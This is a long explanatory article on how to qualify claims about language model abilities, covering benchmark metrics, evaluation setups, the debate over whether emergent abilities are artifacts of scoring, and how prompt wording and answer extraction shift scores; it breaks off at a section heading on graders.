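# How to qualify claims about what language models can do

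## What does a claim about a language model's ability say, and what does it leave out?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. When a user types a question, the model produces an answer one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions. Developers cannot list in advance everything the finished model will be able to do, so people find out by testing it and report the results as capability claims. A capability claim, such as "the model can pass the bar exam", states that a model can or cannot do some kind of task. A qualifier is a condition or limit that the writer attaches to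 the claim to show what it does and does not cover.

The word "model" in such a claim can refer to different things. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat the model as a single mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a number for every token in the vocabulary. That function cannot hold a conversation by itself. It needs a tokenizer to cut text into tokens, and a sampling procedure that turns the numbers into probabilities and picks the next token, often by chance, so the same question may get different answers. Companies usually add instructions that the user never sees and filters on inputs and outputs, and sometimes a link to a search engine or to a program that runs code. Harding and Sharadin count all these components as background conditions of a test, but most users reasonably consider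 them part of the model because they interact with the whole product.

### From a test run to a headline

Researchers test language models mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule, or metric, for scoring the answers. The metric may give partial credit, or it may require an exact match, where an answer earns a point only if it is identical to the correct one. Before running the test, researchers choose the prompt (the wording of each item), the model version and the grader, which may be a person, a short script or another language model. They also decide whether the model may use tools, how many attempts it gets and how much computing it may use. These choices make up the evaluation setup.

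The score itself is usually a plain average. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as an error rate:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ a test item, $y_i$ its correct answer, $n$ the number of items and $\ell$ the metric. Under exact match, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a model with an error of 0.25 scores 75%. But people want to know how the model would do on similar items outside the test. The average is a sound estimate of that if the model has not learned from the test items (their presence in its training data is called contamination), the items are a random sample of the kind of problem in question, and there are enough of them.

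A number becomes a claim only when someone interprets it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical system that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The measurement is 75%, which an evaluator interprets as proficiency in competition-level algebra. From the same 15 correct answers, someone else claims that the system has human-level mathematical reasoning, which a newspaper could shorten to "AI now reasons like a mathematician".

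### "Model A can add large numbers"

Suppose a company announces that Model A can add large numbers. Researchers have tested real models on this task, and their results show how much the claim leaves unspecified.

An accountant and a cryptographer will understand "large numbers" differently. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of whole numbers, from one to 100 digits long, to a group of 2025 models that included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without tools, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The decline was also uneven. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which fits the way its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three.

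The name "Model A" is also imprecise, since one name may cover several versions and each version several settings. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave GPT-5 the same 500 additions and subtractions at two reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the model used an average of 3,779 tokens per problem, mostly to work out the answer, and got 98.4% exactly right. At the lowest, it used 21 tokens and got 76.6% exactly right. They also scored the answers with a partial-credit metric, roughly the share of digits that were right before the first mistake. On that metric, the model scored 100.0 at the highest setting and 93.7 at the lowest, which reduced the gap from almost 22 points to about six.

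Exact match also leaves room for judgement. Bie and colleagues used it but read the replies generously, counting a reply as correct if it mentioned the right sum, even if it ended with a wrong one. However, they marked a reply wrong if it gave the right sum with a space in the middle.

The announcement also leaves out the number of sums. Bie and colleagues set 100 at each length, but a company demonstration might include only three. The number of tries at each sum matters too. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a certain sum right on each of five independent tries, it will get it right at least once about 97% of the time ($1-0.5^5$). A tester who keeps only the best of five tries will therefore make the model seem much better at addition than customers will find it.

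A claim about a model's arithmetic means something different when the model can use a calculator. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model translates the question into code and an ordinary interpreter runs it, so the computed result is exact by construction. The model still has to understand the question and use the tool properly, and it can fail at that. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it added long numbers far more accurately, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that accuracy at summing the digits of a number rose from 83.2% to 97.8% with a calculator. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a model used one. Kreitner and colleagues forbade calculators in their instructions but could not check what the commercial systems did out of sight,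 so they treat those systems' scores as an upper bound.

It would also help to know who ran the test. A first-party result comes from the model's developer and a third-party result from anyone else. The developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a high score. Readers can seldom compare results from different parties. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported any for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

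### Performance and ability

Even if the company fills every one of these gaps, the reader learns only how Model A performed. Whether the model can add is a separate question. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished between performance and competence in this way. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates the difference with two students. One passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and the other knows the subject but fails because of anxiety.

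Like the two students, a language model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's correct answer is not evidence that it can add. A model trained on the test items may likewise do well without having the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists ordinary obstacles that can make a model fail at something it is able to do, including the format of the prompt and limits on the length of the output. Elicitation is the work of removing such obstacles through better prompts, tools or further training. If a tester has done little elicitation, a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

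Harding and Sharadin propose a definition that covers both cases: a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they take no position on whether a model is an agent that can literally try. "Reliably" rules out luck, since a program that prints random tokens will sometimes print a correct sum. The condition about trying rules out cases where the model was doing something else, such as obeying an order to say 57. The reliability required depends on the task. Someone adding up invoices might want 999 successes in 1,000, but for a harmful task even one success may be too many.

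### What different claims need

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, gives "model A can be used as a calculator" and "model A is intelligent" as example claims. An arithmetic test provides direct evidence about the first but very little about the second. Salaudeen and colleagues, whose work the brief summarises, give the general rule that a claim needs more evidence the wider the gap between it and what was measured. Six kinds of claim about the hypothetical Model A show how the gap widens.

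"Model A got 96% of 500 sums right" reports a score on those 500 sums. Given the evaluation setup and honest records, it is either true or false.

To support the claim "Model A adds better than Model B", both models must have faced the same setup, and the difference must be larger than chance would produce. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions. Their confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with each result) may overlap, in which case there may be no statistical reason to call either one better. Which model or setting scores higher can also depend on the metric. On the addition problems of Kreitner and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more exact answers with extensive reasoning than with minimal reasoning (91.0% against 82.2%), but scored lower by partial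 credit (97.4 against 99.6).

"Model A is good at arithmetic" ascribes a general ability, so the claim depends on the test's construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability its name suggests. A test of only addition and subtraction would be a poor test of arithmetic. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting got 76.6% of the additions and subtractions right, but only 14.2% of the multiplications. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often skip the check for construct validity and report a benchmark result as if it were a general capability. The problem persists within a single type of task. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes strong models that did reasonably well on ordering problems up to a certain complexity but failed across the full range, and changing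 only the vocabulary changed which model did better.

"Addition appeared suddenly once the models grew large enough" describes an emergent ability, which is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and appears abruptly and unpredictably with scale. Supporting this claim requires results from models of different sizes and some assurance that the jump is not an artifact of the metric.

People tend to accept negative claims, such as "Model A cannot add 50-digit numbers," on less evidence than positive ones. But negative claims are harder to establish, because a failure under one setup leaves all the other setups untried. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that clearly raised accuracy, which makes their negative result more convincing, though it still covers only particular models without tools. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar case from sociology,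 a contest to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds would turn out. Among 160 submissions, the best score on any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. They still decline to conclude that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because the data covered only 4,242 families and lacked facts that mattered. A negative claim about language models in general is even weaker, since the next release may refute it.

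"Model A will help bookkeepers make fewer mistakes" is a claim about what happens when people use the model. It depends on external validity, which is how well a test result holds in real use, and on what bookkeepers do with the model's answers. The direct way to test it is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns bookkeepers to work with or without the model. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people's scores may rise with AI help while their own skill does not, so a trial that measures only assisted work cannot show that anyone has become better at bookkeeping.

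### Who depends on the missing conditions

The immediate problem for researchers is comparing scores. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to an outside organisation's run of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark. The score is the model's accuracy on one subset of that version, advanced mathematics. Anyone who compares it with another "MATH" score may be comparing results from two different tests.

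Many organisations that adopt AI have no staff who can evaluate it, so they use whatever scores are available. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) observes that these scores look rigorous but may offer only weak guidance about where a system will fail in a particular workplace. A firm that buys Model A to reconcile its accounts needs to know whether it can handle decimals, negative numbers and badly formatted spreadsheets, and the claim that it "can add large numbers" covers none of these.

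Journalists often work from an announcement that omits the conditions attached to a claim, so they cannot report them. Lawmakers read the coverage and sometimes write the scores into law. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Developers of models classified this way have considerably more obligations. If the benchmark does not measure the risk, those obligations will fall on developers of some harmless models, and some dangerous models will escape them.

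## Can the choice of metric make an ability appear suddenly?

The GPT-5 results of Kreitner and colleagues showed that a different metric can shrink the gap between two scores. A different metric can also change the shape of a curve. Researchers who plot scores against model size sometimes see a flat line near zero followed by a steep climb, and report that the largest models have suddenly gained an ability. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether such climbs come from the models or from the metric.

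### Two meanings of "emergence"

The word "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts follow principles that nobody could work out from the parts alone. Hong and Hong (2025) give the example of water in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. The forces between water molecules vary smoothly, but the density changes abruptly when water turns to vapour. Physicists call this a phase transition. To show emergence in this sense, a researcher has to find that the system itself reorganises.

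In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) narrowed Anderson's idea for language models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which anyone can check from test scores without knowing what happens inside the model. They added that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. On a chart, scores stay near chance (the score expected from random guessing) up to some model size, then rise well above chance.

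People easily confuse the two meanings. For example, the 2025 review *Emergence* credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a phase transition concrete and rigorous. But Wei and colleagues' evidence was a set of score curves, and they acknowledged that there were few compelling explanations for the curves.

Taken literally, the narrow definition covers almost any ability of a large model, because a small enough model, such as one with two parameters, can do next to nothing. Wei accepts this point in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. The reports attracted attention because of two further properties, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) call sharpness and unpredictability in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* A sharp ability seems to go from absent to present at once, and an unpredictable one appears at a model size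 nobody foresaw.

### The jumps that researchers reported

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from published results. One was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, given to different sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. Scores stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

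The size at which a jump came depended on how the developers had built the model. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, Google's PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different way of splitting up digits may explain this. Similarly, a method of training models to follow instructions at first helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A statement that an ability "emerges at 68 billion parameters" therefore applies to models built in a particular way at a particular time.

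Conclusions drawn from models' failures were just as provisional. GPT-3 stayed at chance on a test of word meanings even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and without the redesign they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues themselves warned that all-or-nothing metrics, such as exact match on a long answer, may make many small improvements look like emergence. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped by measuring cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss improved steadily among the smaller models, even though their scores had not changed. They still thought the metric was an incomplete explanation, because the jump remained on three tasks under metrics that give partial credit, and jumps also occurred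 on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the warning into a mathematical argument. It starts from cross-entropy loss for a single token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the model is certain of the correct token, the loss is 0. If it gives that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. Researchers have found that the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, a regularity they call a scaling law. Suppose it follows a power law:

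$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha<0$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is a positive constant. Because $\alpha$ is negative, the loss falls as $N$ grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula as an illustration, and their argument would work with any smooth decrease in loss.

Reversing the logarithm gives the probability that the model gets one token right:

$$p=e^{-L(N)}$$

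This also changes smoothly with size. Now suppose that the correct answer to a sum is $k$ tokens long. Under exact match, the model scores only if it gets every token right, which happens with probability

$$\text{exact match}\approx p^{k}$$

A tester could instead count the wrong tokens in each answer. The expected number is

$$\text{wrong tokens}\approx k(1-p)$$

The second formula is a straight line in $p$, while the first is a curve that stays close to zero over a wide range of $p$ and then rises steeply. The table shows an example with five-token answers. Its model sizes are calculated with $c$ equal to one billion and $\alpha$ equal to $-1$, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from any real model.

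| Parameters (billions) | Chance of getting one token right ($p$) | Exact match on 5 tokens ($p^5$) | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 99.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Exact match gains about three percentage points when $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but 42 points when $p$ rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one in both cases. A researcher who tested only the models with 0.8, 1.4 and 9.5 billion parameters would see exact-match scores of roughly 0%, 3% and 59%, and might well report a sudden ability.

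A short test makes the curve look even more abrupt. The smallest model in the table answers about one sum in 400 correctly ($0.3^5 = 0.00243$). On a test of 100 sums, it has about a 78% chance of getting none right, since $(1-0.00243)^{100}\approx 0.78$. A tester who saw that score might conclude that the model cannot add, although a confidence interval would include small success rates above zero. On 10,000 sums, the same model would get about 24 right on average.

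Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way. The usual rule gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, if the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, would hardly change.

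The formula $p^k$ assumes that the model has the same chance of getting each token right and that a mistake on one token does not affect the others. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they find that the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves. The error can still be large. Suppose the answers are five tokens long, and a model gets half of them entirely right and the other half entirely wrong. Its chance of getting any given token right is 0.5, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 3% instead of the true 50%. Mistakes in addition can cluster like this because one wrong carry may spoil several digits.

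### Testing the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they had the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the correct answer. On that metric, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more problems and found that even the smaller models got some exactly right, more often than chance would allow. As answers grew longer, accuracy fell roughly as $p^k$ predicts. This is good evidence that the metric produced these particular jumps, since the answers stayed the same. However, with only four models, the researchers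 could not see what happened at the sizes in between.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also analyzed results from BIG-Bench. It scored each performance curve by comparing the total change in performance with the typical change from one model size to the next, so a curve that rises mostly in one step scores high. By this measure, at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

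That percentage should be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks scored with these two metrics. If the metrics were also used to score most of the tasks, most of the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, and that the jumps did not appear under the others. They also took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Other researchers have since disputed this result.

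For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in models that process images. One set of small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a metric that counted only the images whose error was below a fixed threshold, and an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

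The BIG-Bench results are also at risk of selection bias. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give about 88,000 combinations (the paper rounds this to a million, which is too high). Some curves would look abrupt by chance, and a researcher who searches for abrupt curves will find them.

Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious than their paper's title. They leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities, and claim only that the ones reported so far were probably products of the analysis. That caveat matters because the paper later reached the US Congress.

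### Do smooth metrics settle the matter?

In his blog post, Wei replies that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. The table above supports his point about usefulness. A model that gets 90% of tokens right still gets 41% of five-token sums wrong, so a bookkeeper could not rely on it. At 99%, it gets 5% of sums wrong, which makes a big difference to the bookkeeper even though the model improved gradually.

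*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a binary metric but improves continuously under a finer one. The answer depends on the claim. Exact-match scores alone can support the claim that models became accurate enough for a particular job within a narrow range of sizes, but the claim that something inside the models changed abruptly needs other evidence.

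Wei's other main reply is that researchers found the smooth metrics after seeing the jumps, so those metrics do not prove that anyone could have predicted the jumps. When he wrote the post, he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. He notes that the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some tests was predictable from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing, whereas other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half as much.

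The derivation suggests a way to make such a forecast. A tester could measure $p$ in several small models, extend the trend to a larger model and raise the predicted $p$ to the power $k$. This would work only if mistakes were independent enough and the trend continued. Forecasting is harder for multiple-choice questions, where the outcome also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

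Wei also rejects the idea that the jumps come from how the results are plotted. Most of these charts use a logarithmic scale for size, on which each step multiplies the number of parameters. He replotted the arithmetic results on a linear scale and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also addresses the objection that more closely spaced model sizes would fill in the curve. He replies that the curve would still stay flat for a long stretch and then rise, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part.

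### Flat stretches that survive a continuous metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) responded more directly to Schaeffer and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained their own models to control the conditions. They tested three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, repeatedly during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text. All the models had the same mixture of English and Chinese training data, tokenizer and basic design.

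The researchers plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss, which is the average loss on the training text, instead of against size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, however large they were. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and an English and a Chinese set of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. Du and colleagues describe the pattern as

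$$\text{score above chance}=\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the pre-training loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they show that it can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 show that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the models in the experiment reached such scores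 only after their loss had passed the threshold.

The same objection applies to the Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues reported for LaMDA. Du and colleagues think those scores were divided by the number of options, because they would otherwise be implausibly low. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth curve reflected the smaller models becoming less confident in their guesses. Confirming this would require checking the original calculation. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2022 on three multiple-choice tasks, where the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, then separated at the size where accuracy rose.

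Du and colleagues therefore have good evidence that scores stay flat before the threshold even without all-or-nothing scoring. After the threshold, the scores climb gradually rather than jumping. They applied the continuous metrics only to the two exam benchmarks and scored the mathematical problems by exact match. The threshold value of 2.2 is also specific to their data and tokenizer, so other developers could not apply it to their own models.

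Smaller experiments give some evidence that loss is the better measure of progress. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied models that had to recall and continue number sequences. Larger models learned to do this after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly learned it at about the same loss. The smallest model was an exception in one comparison.

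Some abilities may require a minimum model size whatever the metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve an artificial retrieval task at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage thesis. The result refutes the idea that a smaller model's lack of an ability is always an illusion, but it does not show whether GPT-3's arithmetic involved such a limit.

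Loss can also fail to show a change. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare. Their vocabulary statistics showed a fairly abrupt shift from fragments to whole words, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. One tiny model is weak evidence, particularly since the researchers tried several statistics. Still, average loss covers every token in a text, so it could easily fail to show a change that affects only a few of them.

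### How much depends on luck in training

Most emergence charts show one training run for each model size. The developer starts each run from random parameters and usually shuffles the data, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. If models of the same size can have very different abilities when trained with different seeds, a jump between two sizes may be partly due to a lucky run.

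In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models received hints about the position of each digit and wrote their answers backwards, which makes the task easier. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did poorly. Depending on the random seed, performance across the same model sizes could rise smoothly or jump suddenly.

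As model size increased, the most common result jumped, but the share of runs that succeeded, reaching at least 20% accuracy, generally rose gradually. The exception was at the smallest sizes, where the share changed sharply as successful runs first became possible. With one run per size, a researcher could easily mistake the size at which most runs succeed for the minimum size needed to learn the task.

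Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous measure, so the groups did not come from exact match. This is a problem both for the view that smooth metrics always remove the jump and for the view that an ability switches on at one particular size.

They found a similar split on MMLU with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took finished models, replaced the last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained them further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, some of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0% and others reached 25% or more. Guessing earns 25%, so the models scoring near 0% were failing to give a valid answer at all. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored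 around or above chance. Part of what appears suddenly on MMLU may therefore be the ability to answer a multiple-choice question in the required format, which is much less impressive than knowledge of law or medicine.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of abrupt learning. It uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The models tested had 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers that began to repeat and had to predict the next one. The probability it gave to the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models usually learned the task earlier, but the timing varied from seed to seed, and some of the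 smallest models never learned it.

Baherwani and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. At the moment of the jump, some heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the tokens needed for the task. Copying the new attention patterns from 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. This is close to emergence in Anderson's sense, because it links an abrupt change in behaviour to a reorganisation inside the system.

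However, these jumps happen during the training of one model, not between a small finished model and a large one. If each model learns abruptly but at a random time, the average across many runs can still improve gradually with size. The tasks were simple, the main analysis used a single test item for each, and the largest model was hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3. Nobody has shown that a whole skill such as legal reasoning appears the same way.

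An abrupt change may also be predictable, at least in small models. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) forecasts when a capability would appear in Pythia models. It fits a constant to five models and uses it unchanged to predict the result for six others. All six results came within the 25% margin announced in advance, with a median error of 5%. A second method needed only one measurement, taken after 0.36% of training, when the models did not yet show the capability, and had a median error of 12.8%. The test was not very demanding, because five of the six models were close relatives of the original ones, trained on a version of the data without duplicates. However, OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, also gave almost the same constant.

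### What an emergence claim should state

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy does not show a sudden change in the model. Many of the abilities on the 2022 lists have no better evidence of sudden change than such a jump. But "emergence is a mirage" is too strong. Du and colleagues found flat stretches under a continuous metric, Zhao and colleagues found separate groups of successful and failed runs, and Baherwani and colleagues traced abrupt improvements to changes inside small models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, still presents the mirage argument as the main challenge to sudden abilities. The later experiments show that this account is incomplete, but the causes of most jumps in large models remain unknown.

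Someone who reports an emergent ability should therefore say whether they mean that smaller models lack the ability, that the improvement is sudden, or that nobody could have predicted it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A claim of unpredictability needs a record of a serious attempt at prediction, including what the researchers measured in the smaller models, because an improvement may have gone unpredicted only because nobody tried to predict it.

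The report should name the metric and also give the result under a continuous metric, calculated from the same outputs where possible. It should state what a guessing model would score on each, since an improvement that only reaches chance is not evidence of ability. If small models score zero, the report should give the number of test items, so readers can judge how high a success rate the test could have missed, and say whether those models gave wrong answers or failed to answer in the required format.

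A report that makes a claim about model size should give the sizes of all the models tested, including those on either side of the jump, and any differences in their data or design. It should also give the number of training runs at each size, which for the largest models will usually be one because of the cost. A researcher who has searched many tasks for jumps should say how many, so that readers can judge whether the result might be due to chance.

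Following these rules, someone could describe the invented models in the table like this: "On 10,000 sums with five-token answers, exact match rose from 0.2% at 0.8 billion parameters to 17% at 2.8 billion and 59% at 9.5 billion, with one training run at each size. The average number of wrong tokens fell from 3.5 to 1.5 and then 0.5." This description shows that the larger models are far more useful for addition, and that the results don't require a sudden change inside them.

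## How much do the test conditions change a score?

Researchers have also measured how much the same model's score changes when they alter a part of the evaluation setup other than the metric. Some alterations barely change the score, and others change it by more than 30 percentage points.

### The wording of the questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on benchmark questions that had been reworded without changing their meaning. Most models lost accuracy and very few gained any, whereas random noise would have raised about as many scores as it lowered. The models' ranking stayed largely the same. One possible explanation for the lower scores is that the models had seen the published wording during training.

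Rewording only the wrong options in a multiple-choice test can lower a model's score. In an experiment described in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), this reduced accuracy by about 12 to 13% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 6 to 10% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The paper concludes that many errors come from phrasing rather than ignorance. But the result also fits a less flattering explanation, that the original wording helped the models rule out the wrong options.

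Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports tests of seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Rigid scoring rules often marked correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. When another language model graded the answers, scores varied much less across templates, and the models' ranking was more consistent.

### From a reply to a score

Two programs can run the same benchmark differently. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide for practitioners, describes three common ways to pose a multiple-choice question. The program may show the options and compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. It may hide the options and compare the probabilities of the full answer texts, adjusting for length because longer texts are less probable. Or it may let the model write freely and look for an answer in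 the reply. A model can give the right letter the highest probability and still write something else when it answers freely. Chat models may also score very badly if the program leaves out the formatting they need.

In an early case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, noticed conflicting MMLU scores for the same Meta LLaMA model and traced the conflict to different test software, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The article counts more than two dozen such programs and says that scores from supposedly identical tests can differ by as much as 20 points. The research group EleutherAI has tried to make results easier to reproduce with a shared program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which it presents in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

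When a model writes freely, the software has to extract the answer from the reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates this step by scoring the same set of replies with three extraction rules. The replies came from Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, which answered the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K once. Taking the last number in the reply gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a row of hash marks gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. A tester who read a few dozen replies would probably notice that the looser rule was missing correct answers, but a reader couldn't tell this from "54.6% on GSM8K" alone.

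Extracting the answer from a model's reply before scoring it can also change a ranking. *AuditKIT* (2026) compares three models on labelling the sentiment of 100 short texts. The lowest-scoring model caught up with the other two once the software extracted the label from each reply, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

A tester who wants to know which step causes a difference in scores has to change one step at a time. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, sets out a sequence for doing this. The tester starts with a benchmark's original prompts and scoring, then replaces the scoring rule, then the prompts and model settings, and finally uses a language model as the grader. The tester can then compare each score with the one before it.

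### The grader

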